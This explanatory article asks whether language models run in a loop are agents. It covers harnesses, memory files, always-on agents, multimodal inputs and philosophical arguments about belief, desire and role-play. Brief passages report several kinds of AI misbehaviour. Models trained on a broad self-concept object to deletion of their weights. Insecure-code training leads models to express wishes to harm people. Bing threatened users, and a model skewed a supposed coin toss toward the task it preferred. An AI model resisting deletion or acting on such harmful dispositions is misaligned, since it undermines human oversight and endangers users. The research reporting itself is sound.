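# Is a continuously running language model a general agent? Text-only models compared with systems that see, hear, touch and move

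## How a language model is run continuously, and what it perceives

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) of a text. Most language models in use are trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own, a model takes in a text and produces a continuation. Since 2022 programmers have also built software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the commands it generates (such as a web search or an edit to a file) and adds the results to its next input. Companies sell this combination of model and software as an "AI agent", and some versions now work for weeks with little supervision. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether the combination is an agent. They disagree especially about whether a general agent, one that can pursue many different goals over many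 steps in varied surroundings, needs senses, a body or the ability to learn from its own experience.

### A single call

Before a model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of n tokens gives the model's probability for the whole text:

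P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". During training, the error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the average error over a large body of text. Further training rewards particular kinds of output, such as a computer program that passes its tests, and adjusts the same weights again. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed.

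To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. Even a single answer therefore involves a loop, and nothing from outside enters it while it runs.

The context window limits how many tokens the model can take into account at one time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that this limit covers input and output together. A call does not change the model's weights, so a second call with a new prompt (the input text) starts from the same network as the first. Chat programs appear to remember a conversation because they send all of it again with every message, and Codex does the same with its own history. According to Bolin, OpenAI keeps each request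 "fully stateless", partly to serve customers who do not allow it to store their data. The company does keep intermediate computations for the beginnings of prompts it has already processed, but this only saves time and money and gives the model no information that the prompt lacks.

### The loop

Engineers call the program around the model a harness. It builds the prompts, handles the model's answers, runs the tools and keeps the records. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

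Codex, for example, works on files on the user's own computer. The program first assembles a prompt, which contains general instructions, a list of the available tools and the format each one expects, the folders the model may change, and the name of the current folder, followed by the user's request. The model then generates a response, which sometimes contains a tool call. This is structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs. It might name the tool that runs commands and include a command to print the contents of a file. The model only outputs tokens, so the program parses the tool call and runs the command.

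Next the program appends the tool call and its result to the old prompt and sends everything back to the model, which can now use the result. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. They stop when the model generates a message to the user with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

Because the prompt grows with every round, a long task would eventually overflow the context window. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, offers a feature that deletes old tool calls and their results as the limit approaches. Codex instead replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a set length. In an early version, the user had to ask for this, and the model wrote an ordinary summary. The current version works automatically and includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.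 Both methods can lose details, and the model can't recover them unless the program has stored them somewhere else.

For this reason, developers give models memory files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a model a directory in which it can create, read, change and delete files through tool calls, and the files persist from one session to the next. The program does not load them all at the start, so the model has to request a file as an action in the loop, and the text then enters the context window like any other result.

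The invented example below puts the pieces together. A user has asked to hear when seats for a sold-out Saturday concert become available.

| Call | What starts it | What the model generates | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at 14:00 | The user's request | A request to fetch the concert hall's ticket page | Fetches the page and appends its text: Saturday sold out, returned tickets on sale from 18:00 |
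| 2, at 14:00 | The text of the page | A request to save a note ("Wants Saturday seats, check page after 18:00") and to set a timer for 18:05 | Saves the note, sets the timer and stops calling the model |
| 3, at 18:05 | The timer | A request to fetch the ticket page | Fetches the page and appends its text: two seats left for Saturday |
| 4, at 18:05 | The text of the page | A message to the user that two seats are available | Sends the message and stops |

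The model computes nothing for this user between the second call and the third. At 18:05 the program builds a new prompt from the general instructions, the time and the saved note. If the note had left out the day of the concert, the program could not have recovered it from the model in the third call and would have needed a saved transcript.

### What starts the next call

In the example, a result, a timer and a message from the user each set off a call, and these are the usual triggers in commercial systems too. An "always-on" agent appears to the user to be always on, but it spends most of its time asleep, according to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers. An event wakes the agent, which completes a stretch of work that the guide calls a run, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Anthropic advises developers to put events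 into a stored list, from which a separate program takes them. If each source of events called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an agent through their messaging apps, calls the model on a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a version that called the model every 30 minutes by default and instructed it to read and follow a short checklist. If nothing on the list needed attention, the model was to reply with a fixed phrase, which the program discarded without showing it to the user. If the checklist file existed but was effectively empty, the program skipped the call to save money. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced this mechanism, and the usual default is still a check every 30 minutes. The end of a background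 task can also prompt a follow-up without a timer.

Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* calls agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". On Cloudflare's system, stored data and schedules survive a restart, but anything a program held only in working memory is lost. An agent's model can also change. OpenClaw lets an owner assign one model to the periodic checks and another to the main conversation, so a single agent, with one name and one set of files, can run on two sets of weights.

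Other systems do not pause between calls. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built a loop that called a model again as soon as it finished a response. The prompt stated that the model had no task and could do what it wanted. The model's final response in each cycle became a private note for the next, and the model could also store and search memories or send a message to a human operator. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run. This is closer to unbroken activity than a check every half hour, but it is still a series of separate calls. Information passes through the network in one direction, from input to output, and returns only when the program feeds it back.

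Running a language model continuously means calling it repeatedly, with stored text linking the calls. The engineering doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether these calls make up one continuing agent.

### From ReAct to always-on agents

The loop is older than products such as Codex and OpenClaw. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", which prompts a model to write a thought, take an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result, and repeat. ReAct worked better than a version without the written thoughts. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made the idea famous. A user typed a goal, and the program had OpenAI's models break it into smaller tasks and work through them using a web browser and files. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, and Peter Steinberger published the first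 version of OpenClaw that November.

Large companies followed in 2026 with agents for the general public. Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI launched its Dots agents on September 29. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each Dots agent works from its own computer in the cloud and can reach more than 4,000 apps. When a Dots agent has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help its owner, and during this time it can read the owner's apps but not change anything in them.

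The basic cycle has hardly changed in these four years. Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents to better judgment in the newest models and to lower prices. It reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and that the saving on typical work was 40%. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in this explanation, but lower prices clearly matter for an agent that calls a model thousands of times.

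### How images, sound and movement become tokens

The input to the loop doesn't have to be text. The model turns each text token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. It can also take in an image if other software turns the image into vectors of the same length. In a common method, which Google researchers popularised in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, the software cuts a picture into small squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square holds 768 colour values, which a trained part of the network converts into one vector. The model then processes the image and word vectors together in one sequence. Some systems also match each image vector to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. These entries serve as picture tokens, which a model can generate as well as take in, like the text tokens in its vocabulary.

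Software converts sound in a similar way, by slicing a recording into very short overlapping stretches, measuring the strength of each frequency in them and turning the measurements into vectors. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, from 2022, turns 30 seconds of audio into 1,500 vectors. Models usually receive video as a selection of still frames. They never receive anything that this conversion discards, such as fine print in a shrunken image or a movement between two frames.

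A vision-language-action model generates movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and outputs eight tokens. One determines whether the task ends, three give the change in the position of the robot's hand, three give the change in its rotation, and one gives the opening of the gripper. RT-2 divides the range of each movement into 256 steps, so if the range were ten centimetres, each step would be about 0.4 millimetres. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the program calls the model again. Other designs output many movements at once, as continuous numbers, because a robot often needs commands faster than a large model can generate them one token at a time.

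Most leading commercial models have been multimodal for some time, meaning they take in images, video or sound as well as text. GPT-4 accepted images when OpenAI announced it in March 2023. Google trained its Gemini models on text, images, sound and video from the first version, in December 2023, and Anthropic's Claude has accepted images since March 2024. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, carries out tasks in software through graphical interfaces, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* ranks the model as state of the art at using a computer. A text-only model can also use a computer if a program gives it a written list of the buttons and fields on the screen instead of a screenshot.

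Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, vary more in what input they accept. Meta's Llama 4 and most sizes of Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025, accept images. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, from the same year, accept only text, and a harness can't change that unless the model is trained further.

These details affect how far older arguments still apply. Much of the debate over whether language models understand anything took shape around systems like GPT-3 (2020), which OpenAI trained only on text. The term "LLM" (large language model) has since become less precise. Van Duijn and colleagues use it sometimes for text-only systems and sometimes for models that also process images and tool commands, and they flag the difference where it matters. Many writers do not, and a claim about "LLMs" from 2020 may concern a quite different kind of system from one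 made in 2026.

### Four differences

People who compare language models with animals or robots often treat four separate questions as one: what a system was trained on, what it can perceive, whether its actions change what it perceives next, and whether it learns anything lasting from the result.

The data a model was trained on can differ from what it perceives when it runs. A model trained on millions of photographs may receive only text prompts, though its weights still hold what it learned from the photographs. A text-only model that receives a caption from another program perceives the caption, not the photograph. Perception also differs from action. A multimodal model that answers one question about a picture perceives something, but its answer doesn't affect what it receives, whereas a text-only model in a loop can delete a file and then find it missing.

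Lasting learning causes the most confusion, because it can mean either saving notes or changing the model's weights. A looped model can save a note that changes its behaviour next week while its weights stay the same. Riley reports that a Dots agent learns its owner's preferences from feedback, and stored notes would be enough for that. Learning in the weights ordinarily happens only before release. Developers now train many models by having them attempt tasks with tools and rewarding success, so a text-only model may have had a lot of practice at acting before anyone uses it.

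| System | Trained on | Perceives | Do its actions change what it perceives next? | Does it learn lastingly in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a text-only model | Text, including code | The prompt | No | No |
| Looped text-only model | Text, often with practice at using tools | Text: messages, files, results of commands | Yes, as far as text reports the effects | Through saved notes only |
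| Looped multimodal model using a computer | Text and images, sometimes sound and video | Screenshots and text | Yes: a click or keystroke alters the screen | Through saved notes only |
| Robot run by a vision-language-action model | Text, images and recorded robot movements | Camera images and an instruction, often also the positions of its joints | Yes: movement alters both the view and the objects in it | Usually not, unless developers retrain it on what it recorded |

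A body does not by itself give the robot in the last row lasting learning. The robot usually does no better at this than the text-only model in a loop, and it does worse if it has no saved notes.

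## The view that a language model in a loop is an agent

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. The belief that it is raining is whatever state arises from things like wet windows and, combined with a wish to stay dry, makes someone take an umbrella. The material does not matter, so a computer file could in principle do the job of a group of neurons. The source of the information does not matter either, since a person can learn about the rain by looking outside or by reading a message. On this view, a looped model could be an agent without ever having seen anything, as long as its states are organised in the right way.

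The simplest argument for this view relies only on the loop. Around the time of GPT-4, the blog Squishy Computer argued that agency is feedback, an idea from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, which began in the 1940s. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. On this view, a model that answers one prompt has no such feedback, but it gains agency when someone connects it to a loop. The blog accepts that thermostats, ponds and slime moulds are agents too. Few people would deny that a looped model is an agent in the sense that a thermostat is, so the dispute is about whether it is an agent in a richer sense.

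Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems already have beliefs and desires. This is one step in their answer to the paper's main question, whether an AI system's life can go well or badly for it. The systems they have in mind, which they call language agents, are language models inside a program that lets them observe, remember and plan. The program stores observations, goals and plans as English sentences and gives the relevant ones to the model. The model then generates a plan, and the program carries it out. The stored sentences therefore cause the behaviour, and they do so in the pattern that philosophers call folk psychology. People use this pattern to explain one another's actions, as when they say that someone went to the shop because she wanted milk and believed the shop had some.

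### One character's day in Smallville

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 characters that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a text-only model, generated every character's behaviour. The program described each character's surroundings in sentences such as "there is a stove in the kitchen", and the model generated sentences about what the character did next. Ordinary game software then moved the character's figure across a map.

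One character, Klaus Mueller, lives in a college dorm and is writing a research paper on gentrification. Whatever he perceives goes into his memory stream, a list of sentences with the time of each. He reads a book, he talks to a librarian, a desk in the library is empty. The full list would not fit into the context window, so the program scores every memory and includes only those with the highest totals:

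score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by half a percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, reaching about 0.89 after a day. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the program stores the memory. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking a crush on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 before adding them.

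The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. It sends the model the 100 latest memories and asks for three questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and has the model draw general conclusions from them, with the evidence for each. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The program stores these conclusions alongside the observations, and they affect later answers. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, the version without reflections named Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The version with reflections named Maria, who shares his interest in research.

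The program also uses planning to keep Klaus from repeating himself. When the prompt covered only what Klaus should do at that moment, the model had him eat lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00. The program therefore has the model write a plan for the day in five to eight parts, then break it down into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. With a plan, Klaus had lunch at noon, worked in the library from one and took a walk at three. After each new observation, the program prompts the model to decide whether he should continue with the plan or react.

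The best-known episode is a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to hold it, and gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They scripted nothing else. Isabella invited people she met and decorated the café with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come with her. Five of the twelve invited characters came, including Maria and Klaus. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Isabella's many conversations would be very hard to explain unless she had the goal of holding a party, though they overstate the episode slightly when they write that she met and invited every resident. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had other commitments. The other four expressed interest when asked but had made no plan to go. This shows a weak link between desire and action, which is also common in people.

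Park and colleagues also had 100 people rank interview answers by how believable they were. The full system's believability score was 29.9. It fell to 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 without reflections or plans, and 21.2 without any stored memories. Human workers who answered in character scored 23.0. In a footnote, Park and colleagues compare the characters to animated Disney figures and deny that they have "genuine agency". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw a much stronger conclusion from the system than its builders did.

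### Which theories of belief and desire the argument needs

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what each of the leading theories of the mind implies about a system like Klaus, rather than defending a single theory.

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays the right causal role. The philosopher Jerry Fodor set three conditions: the state has a content that can be true or false, it has causal powers, and the generalisations of folk psychology are largely true of it. A sentence in Klaus's memory stream clearly meets the first two. The third is less certain, because a stored sentence does nothing until the program retrieves it. When a character called Tom was asked about the party, he said he was not sure there was one, but that he had to discuss the election with Isabella when he got there. The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not the memory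 that there was a party. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents a formal model in which a stored part of an agent's identity is active only when it reaches the language model's context. A defender can answer that a belief is the sentence plus a tendency to retrieve it when it matters, and that people also fail to recall things they know.

Other theories require less of a system's internal workings. For dispositionalists such as Robert Stalnaker, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good rational sense of its behaviour. Isabella's party preparations fit both descriptions.

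Some theories of mental states conflict with the argument. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the tendencies that make up a belief, so on his account a language agent without consciousness is a borderline believer at best. Theories that define desire by a tendency to feel pleasure would rule out desires in a system that feels nothing. Psychofunctionalists define mental states by the roles that scientific psychology finds they play in human minds, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that psychofunctionalists may deny that language agents have such states.

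This last concession matters because psychofunctionalists are functionalists too. They agree with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that organisation is what counts, but they mean the detailed organisation of human cognition, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mean the rough pattern known to common sense. Smallville's characters match the rough pattern partly because Park and colleagues designed the program around memories, reflections and plans.

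### A measure of intelligence that requires no particular sense

A second line of support ignores what a system has inside. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. This repeats, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its universal intelligence is:

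Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π (Υ is the Greek letter upsilon) |
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on everything that has happened so far |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, based on the same history |
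| E | The set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An expected reward of 0.8 adds 0.025 to the total if the environment takes 5 bits to describe, and about 0.0008 if it takes 10. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one environment, and a complex one. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to high rewards scores higher.

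The observations can be any symbols. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and the observation is the number 0, 1 or 2. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The score would be the same whether the number came from a camera, a person calling out the result or a line of text. The definition therefore doesn't require sight or touch, and Legg and Hutter set no limits on the agent's inner workings either. A text-only model in a loop qualifies as an agent, and it can adapt to biased coins by using the earlier results in its context window.

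The formula only adds up performance, and does not show that a text channel is good enough for every environment. A cook who sees a pan tipping over and a model that receives written reports from the kitchen get different observations, so formally they are in different environments, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other. A program could convert a small camera picture into text by listing about 150,000 colour values, but this complete list would only help a model that could use it. Legg and Hutter also have the agent and the environment take turns. They do not consider this a serious restriction, but their formula does not reward fast replies, which matter when a real pan is tipping over.

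Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. The ranking of agents can also depend on which basic computer runs the programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the argument for giving simple environments more weight. That argument rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

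Legg and Hutter's measure is also limited as a test of agency, because they count any rule for choosing actions as an agent, including one that just outputs the digits of the square root of e. Even if Klaus ranks above a thermostat on their measure, that doesn't establish that Klaus wants anything.

### The objection that a person wrote the desires

Isabella wanted to hold a party because a researcher typed that she did. The researchers also wrote her character, and van Duijn and colleagues explain that the program puts a character's description into every prompt. One might conclude that the desire belongs to the researcher.

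One reply is that nobody chooses all of their own desires. Hunger comes from evolution and many ambitions come from parents, yet they still belong to the person who acts on them. This shows only that an outside origin is not enough to disqualify a desire. The journal version of *AI Wellbeing* gives a more precise test, meant to explain why characters in novels and companies such as Microsoft lack minds of their own. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each movement explain that movement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that nothing controlled in this way has real beliefs and desires.

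By this test, Isabella is not the researchers' puppet. They wanted a party, but they had no view on whom she would invite or whether Maria would help with the decorations. John Lin, a pharmacist in Smallville, is a less clear case. Users can type commands as a character's "inner voice", and when one told John to run in the local election, he did. He also told his wife and son that he was running, which the user had not told him to do. A system can therefore pass the test for some actions and fail it for others.

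A character's desires can change from those in the original text. Other characters kept suggesting ideas for the party, such as a Shakespeare reading, and Isabella rarely refused. Later she claimed to be very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect this came from the training that makes chat models polite and cooperative. If so, her new interest came more from a general tendency of the model than from her life in Smallville.

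### The objection that the agency belongs to the program

In Smallville, the program around the model determines when Klaus reflects, when he plans his day and how to score his memories. Without this program, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have no continuing record of him. A critic can therefore say that the agency comes from the program, and that the model only writes sentences.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept most of this, because they never claim that the model alone is the agent. They compare it to a person's cerebral cortex, which does most of the thinking but is not the person, and they doubt that a bare model has desires stable enough for agency. Since 2023, however, more of the system's organisation has come from the model's weights. In Codex, for example, the model's output determines the next step, rather than a fixed schedule. This strengthens the case for crediting the model with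 agency, but it also makes the beliefs and desires harder to identify than in Smallville, where they were written as labelled sentences.

The marionette test creates a more serious problem. Many of the prompts in Smallville are questions about a character in the third person, such as whether John should react to seeing his son Eddy on a walk, or what he would say to Eddy. A novelist works through similar questions about characters. If the model has beliefs and desires about what John does, then John is the model's puppet. Philosophers who describe language models as role-players take this idea further. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the evidence for beliefs is much weaker in a bare model than in a language agent. They add that if the bare model does have beliefs and desires, then some AI system still has them. This second reply preserves their conclusion about AI in general, but gives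 up the claim that Klaus and Isabella have beliefs and desires.

Other philosophers treat the bare model as a serious candidate for agency. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs, desires and intentions in language models themselves. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue without relying on functionalism that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it understands and answers questions, and reject the step from "it is autocomplete" to "it is just autocomplete". They point out that Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but not just a basketball player. If they are right, the case for agency in AI is stronger, but there is less reason to count Klaus as an agent separate from the model.

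### Weights, run or whole system

In the concert ticket example, the weights are the same for every user, including users with opposite goals, and neither of the two runs covered the whole task. Only the combination of model, memory and tools did, so of these candidates, a functionalist who wants to explain the whole episode would naturally choose the combination.

Engineers usually count the model and its harness together as the agent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats an agent's behaviour as the joint product of both. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) gives a central role to the prompt that describes what the agent is. Such definitions follow practical needs, however, and can include things we wouldn't count as part of a mind. *SIA* (2026) even lists the code that grades the agent's answers as one of its parts.

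The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a narrower candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that people talk to "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to the memory of a conversation, whatever hardware runs it. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, retells his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart and keeps its contents even though many computers around the world maintain it.

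The difficult case is a change of model in the middle of a conversation. On Chalmers's account, the quasi-agent continues because the new model takes over the conversation so far. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the rival view that the individual is one model running on one conversation, so switching models introduces a second individual. Comparing the model to the cerebral cortex makes this view attractive, because a switch replaces the part that does most of the processing.

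Asking the system what it is does not settle the question, because a developer can change its answer by training it on a different description of itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained versions of five models to identify with their weights, with a single running instance, or with the weights together with their tools, access and memory. The versions trained on the last description objected to deletion of the weights in 19 to 70% of responses. In four of the five models, this rate was lower than for the version trained to identify with the weights.

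## The view that the loop imitates an agent or is only part of one

Two objections to counting a looped model as an agent are easy to confuse because both start from the model's training on text. The first is that the output resembles what an agent would write, but nothing in the system has the goals that the text expresses. The second is that the model does real cognitive work but is only one component of an agent, like a single brain region, which would not become a person if someone kept it running in a dish. The second objection would no longer apply if engineers supplied the missing parts, but the first could still apply even if a model had every human ability.

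### One model, many characters

A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Given the opening of a story about a smuggler, it writes the smuggler's plans, and if a customs officer enters the scene, it writes her plans too. If these goals belonged to the model, it would want the shipment both to arrive and to be stopped. Since 2022, a pseudonymous writer known as janus and others have called such a model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. They compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern students taking an exam but are not judged by the students' answers.

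Defenders of the simulator account argue against the view that the model has a single goal of its own, which is to predict text well. They say an agent with this goal should try to make its text more predictable, or to avoid being switched off. A base model's training gives no reason to expect either. The model assigns probabilities to the next token of a passage somebody else wrote, and training corrects them. Its output never affects what it receives next, so training can't reward it for influencing anything.

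Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. A chat program begins the prompt with a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as such a character would. An actor usually studies one part in advance, but the model is more like an improviser who has not yet settled on a part. One can write the idea as a formula:

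P(next token | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next token | c, text), added up over every character c

Suppose the text so far fits a helpful assistant with probability 0.9 and a jealous lover with probability 0.1. The software then randomly picks a reply that the lover would give with probability 0.5 and the assistant with probability 0.01. The lover's probability rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or about 85%, and the model will probably continue in that role. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told users that it loved them and threatened others. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to familiar plots in the training text. They offer their account as a way to describe behaviour and take no position on whether the network contains explicit representations of characters.

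Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose something, perhaps a violin, and answer accordingly, but the chatbot chooses nothing and only generates answers that fit its earlier ones. If it has said the object is not alive, is smaller than a car and is made of wood, then a violin, a chair and a pencil are still possible. When the player gives up, the chatbot names one of them. If the player regenerates this last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had fixed the object at the start. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom version of the game and compares it to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the players secretly agree not to choose a word.

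In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues concede that the model could record an object in a hidden note. Many looped systems keep such notes. A system with "violin" in its memory file would name a violin nearly every time. The game therefore shows that a model with nothing written down has made no commitment, but a harness can supply a commitment to an object or a goal. It is less clear that a note makes the goal the model's own, because a base model would continue just as readily from a note with the opposite goal.

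According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, "not even simulated versions". In terms of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette test, Klaus in Smallville would therefore have no puppeteer. Shanahan and colleagues would still deny that Klaus literally wants anything.

### What later training changes

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and noted that further training might break down the distinction between simulator and character. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on training that rewards success at tasks. Such training removes a premise of the simulator argument, because the model now generates its own steps during training and is rewarded according to their results.

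Training on outcomes can also produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to imitate. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of networks that started from random weights and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. They still think imitation explains much of what current AI assistants do. On their account, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

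Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to write insecure code in answer to simple requests also began to express a wish to harm people. They explain that someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more likely. The same training did not have this broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on stories about human characters. The Assistant picked up the characters' traits although the stories were not about it.

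If the Assistant is a character, the system could still have goals that the character lacks. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might switch to whichever character keeps a user talking, so the system would pursue engagement even though no character had that goal.

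Two observations by Marks and colleagues support different views. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its goals in every text. In the second observation, a user promised to toss a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message and give the result of the toss. It produced "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, some with the sides swapped, the model favoured the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. A neutral simulator of coin tosses would be unlikely to behave this way, and the Assistant's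 preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues do not think these observations settle where the agency lies.

Other work supports the claim that later training changes more than the choice of role. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with this training can recognise when they are generating a text themselves, while base models can't. But the role is not fixed. In an experiment in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant's usual internal state during a conversation with a simulated user in distress.

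The argument from training therefore answers the imitation argument in its original form. A base model will adopt either of two opposite goals, but a model trained in this way shows preferences that persist across many prompts. It is still an open question whether these preferences belong to the network or to the character it nearly always plays, though the distinction matters less when one character dominates.

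### Goals that are only played

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". But if a model playing a swindler can use email and reach a bank account, the victim loses real money. They concede that the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does then looks "a little moot". This is right as a point about safety, but it concerns how much harm the system can do rather than whether it has goals.

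A functionalist can use the same observation to reply that if a desire is whatever state has the right effects, then an imitated desire with all of those effects is a desire. An actor who steals a wallet on stage shows only some of the effects of a thief's desire, because the actor gives the wallet back after the show. To count as a real goal, a model's imitated goal would have to persist through changes of topic, temptations and obstacles, and researchers can test whether it does.

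Shanahan and colleagues similarly use patterns in a model's false statements to tell apart different kinds of role play. A model that is making up an answer will give many different ones when the program regenerates its reply. A model playing an honest person, but trained before Argentina won the World Cup in December 2022, will keep naming France as football's world champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer will adapt its lies to what the buyer knows. It will lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A functionalist would say that a system that kept up such a pattern across a wide enough range of situations had the belief or intention.

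Luciano Floridi (2023), a philosopher of information, treats language models in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* as a new kind of agent that needs no intelligence. An announcement of a later lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. On this view, a looped model that books a concert ticket really acts, though without intending to.

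*The unintelligent agency of generative AI* (2023) objects that ChatGPT does not improve by itself, because a company with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitors and directs it. Other critics argue that a person who supervises a model is part of the acting system, so the system does contain intelligence. Their objection is weaker for agents that work for weeks with little supervision. Floridi's position is compatible with the cybernetic view that feedback is enough for agency, but it conflicts with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim about beliefs and desires. Calling the system an agent does not settle that dispute.

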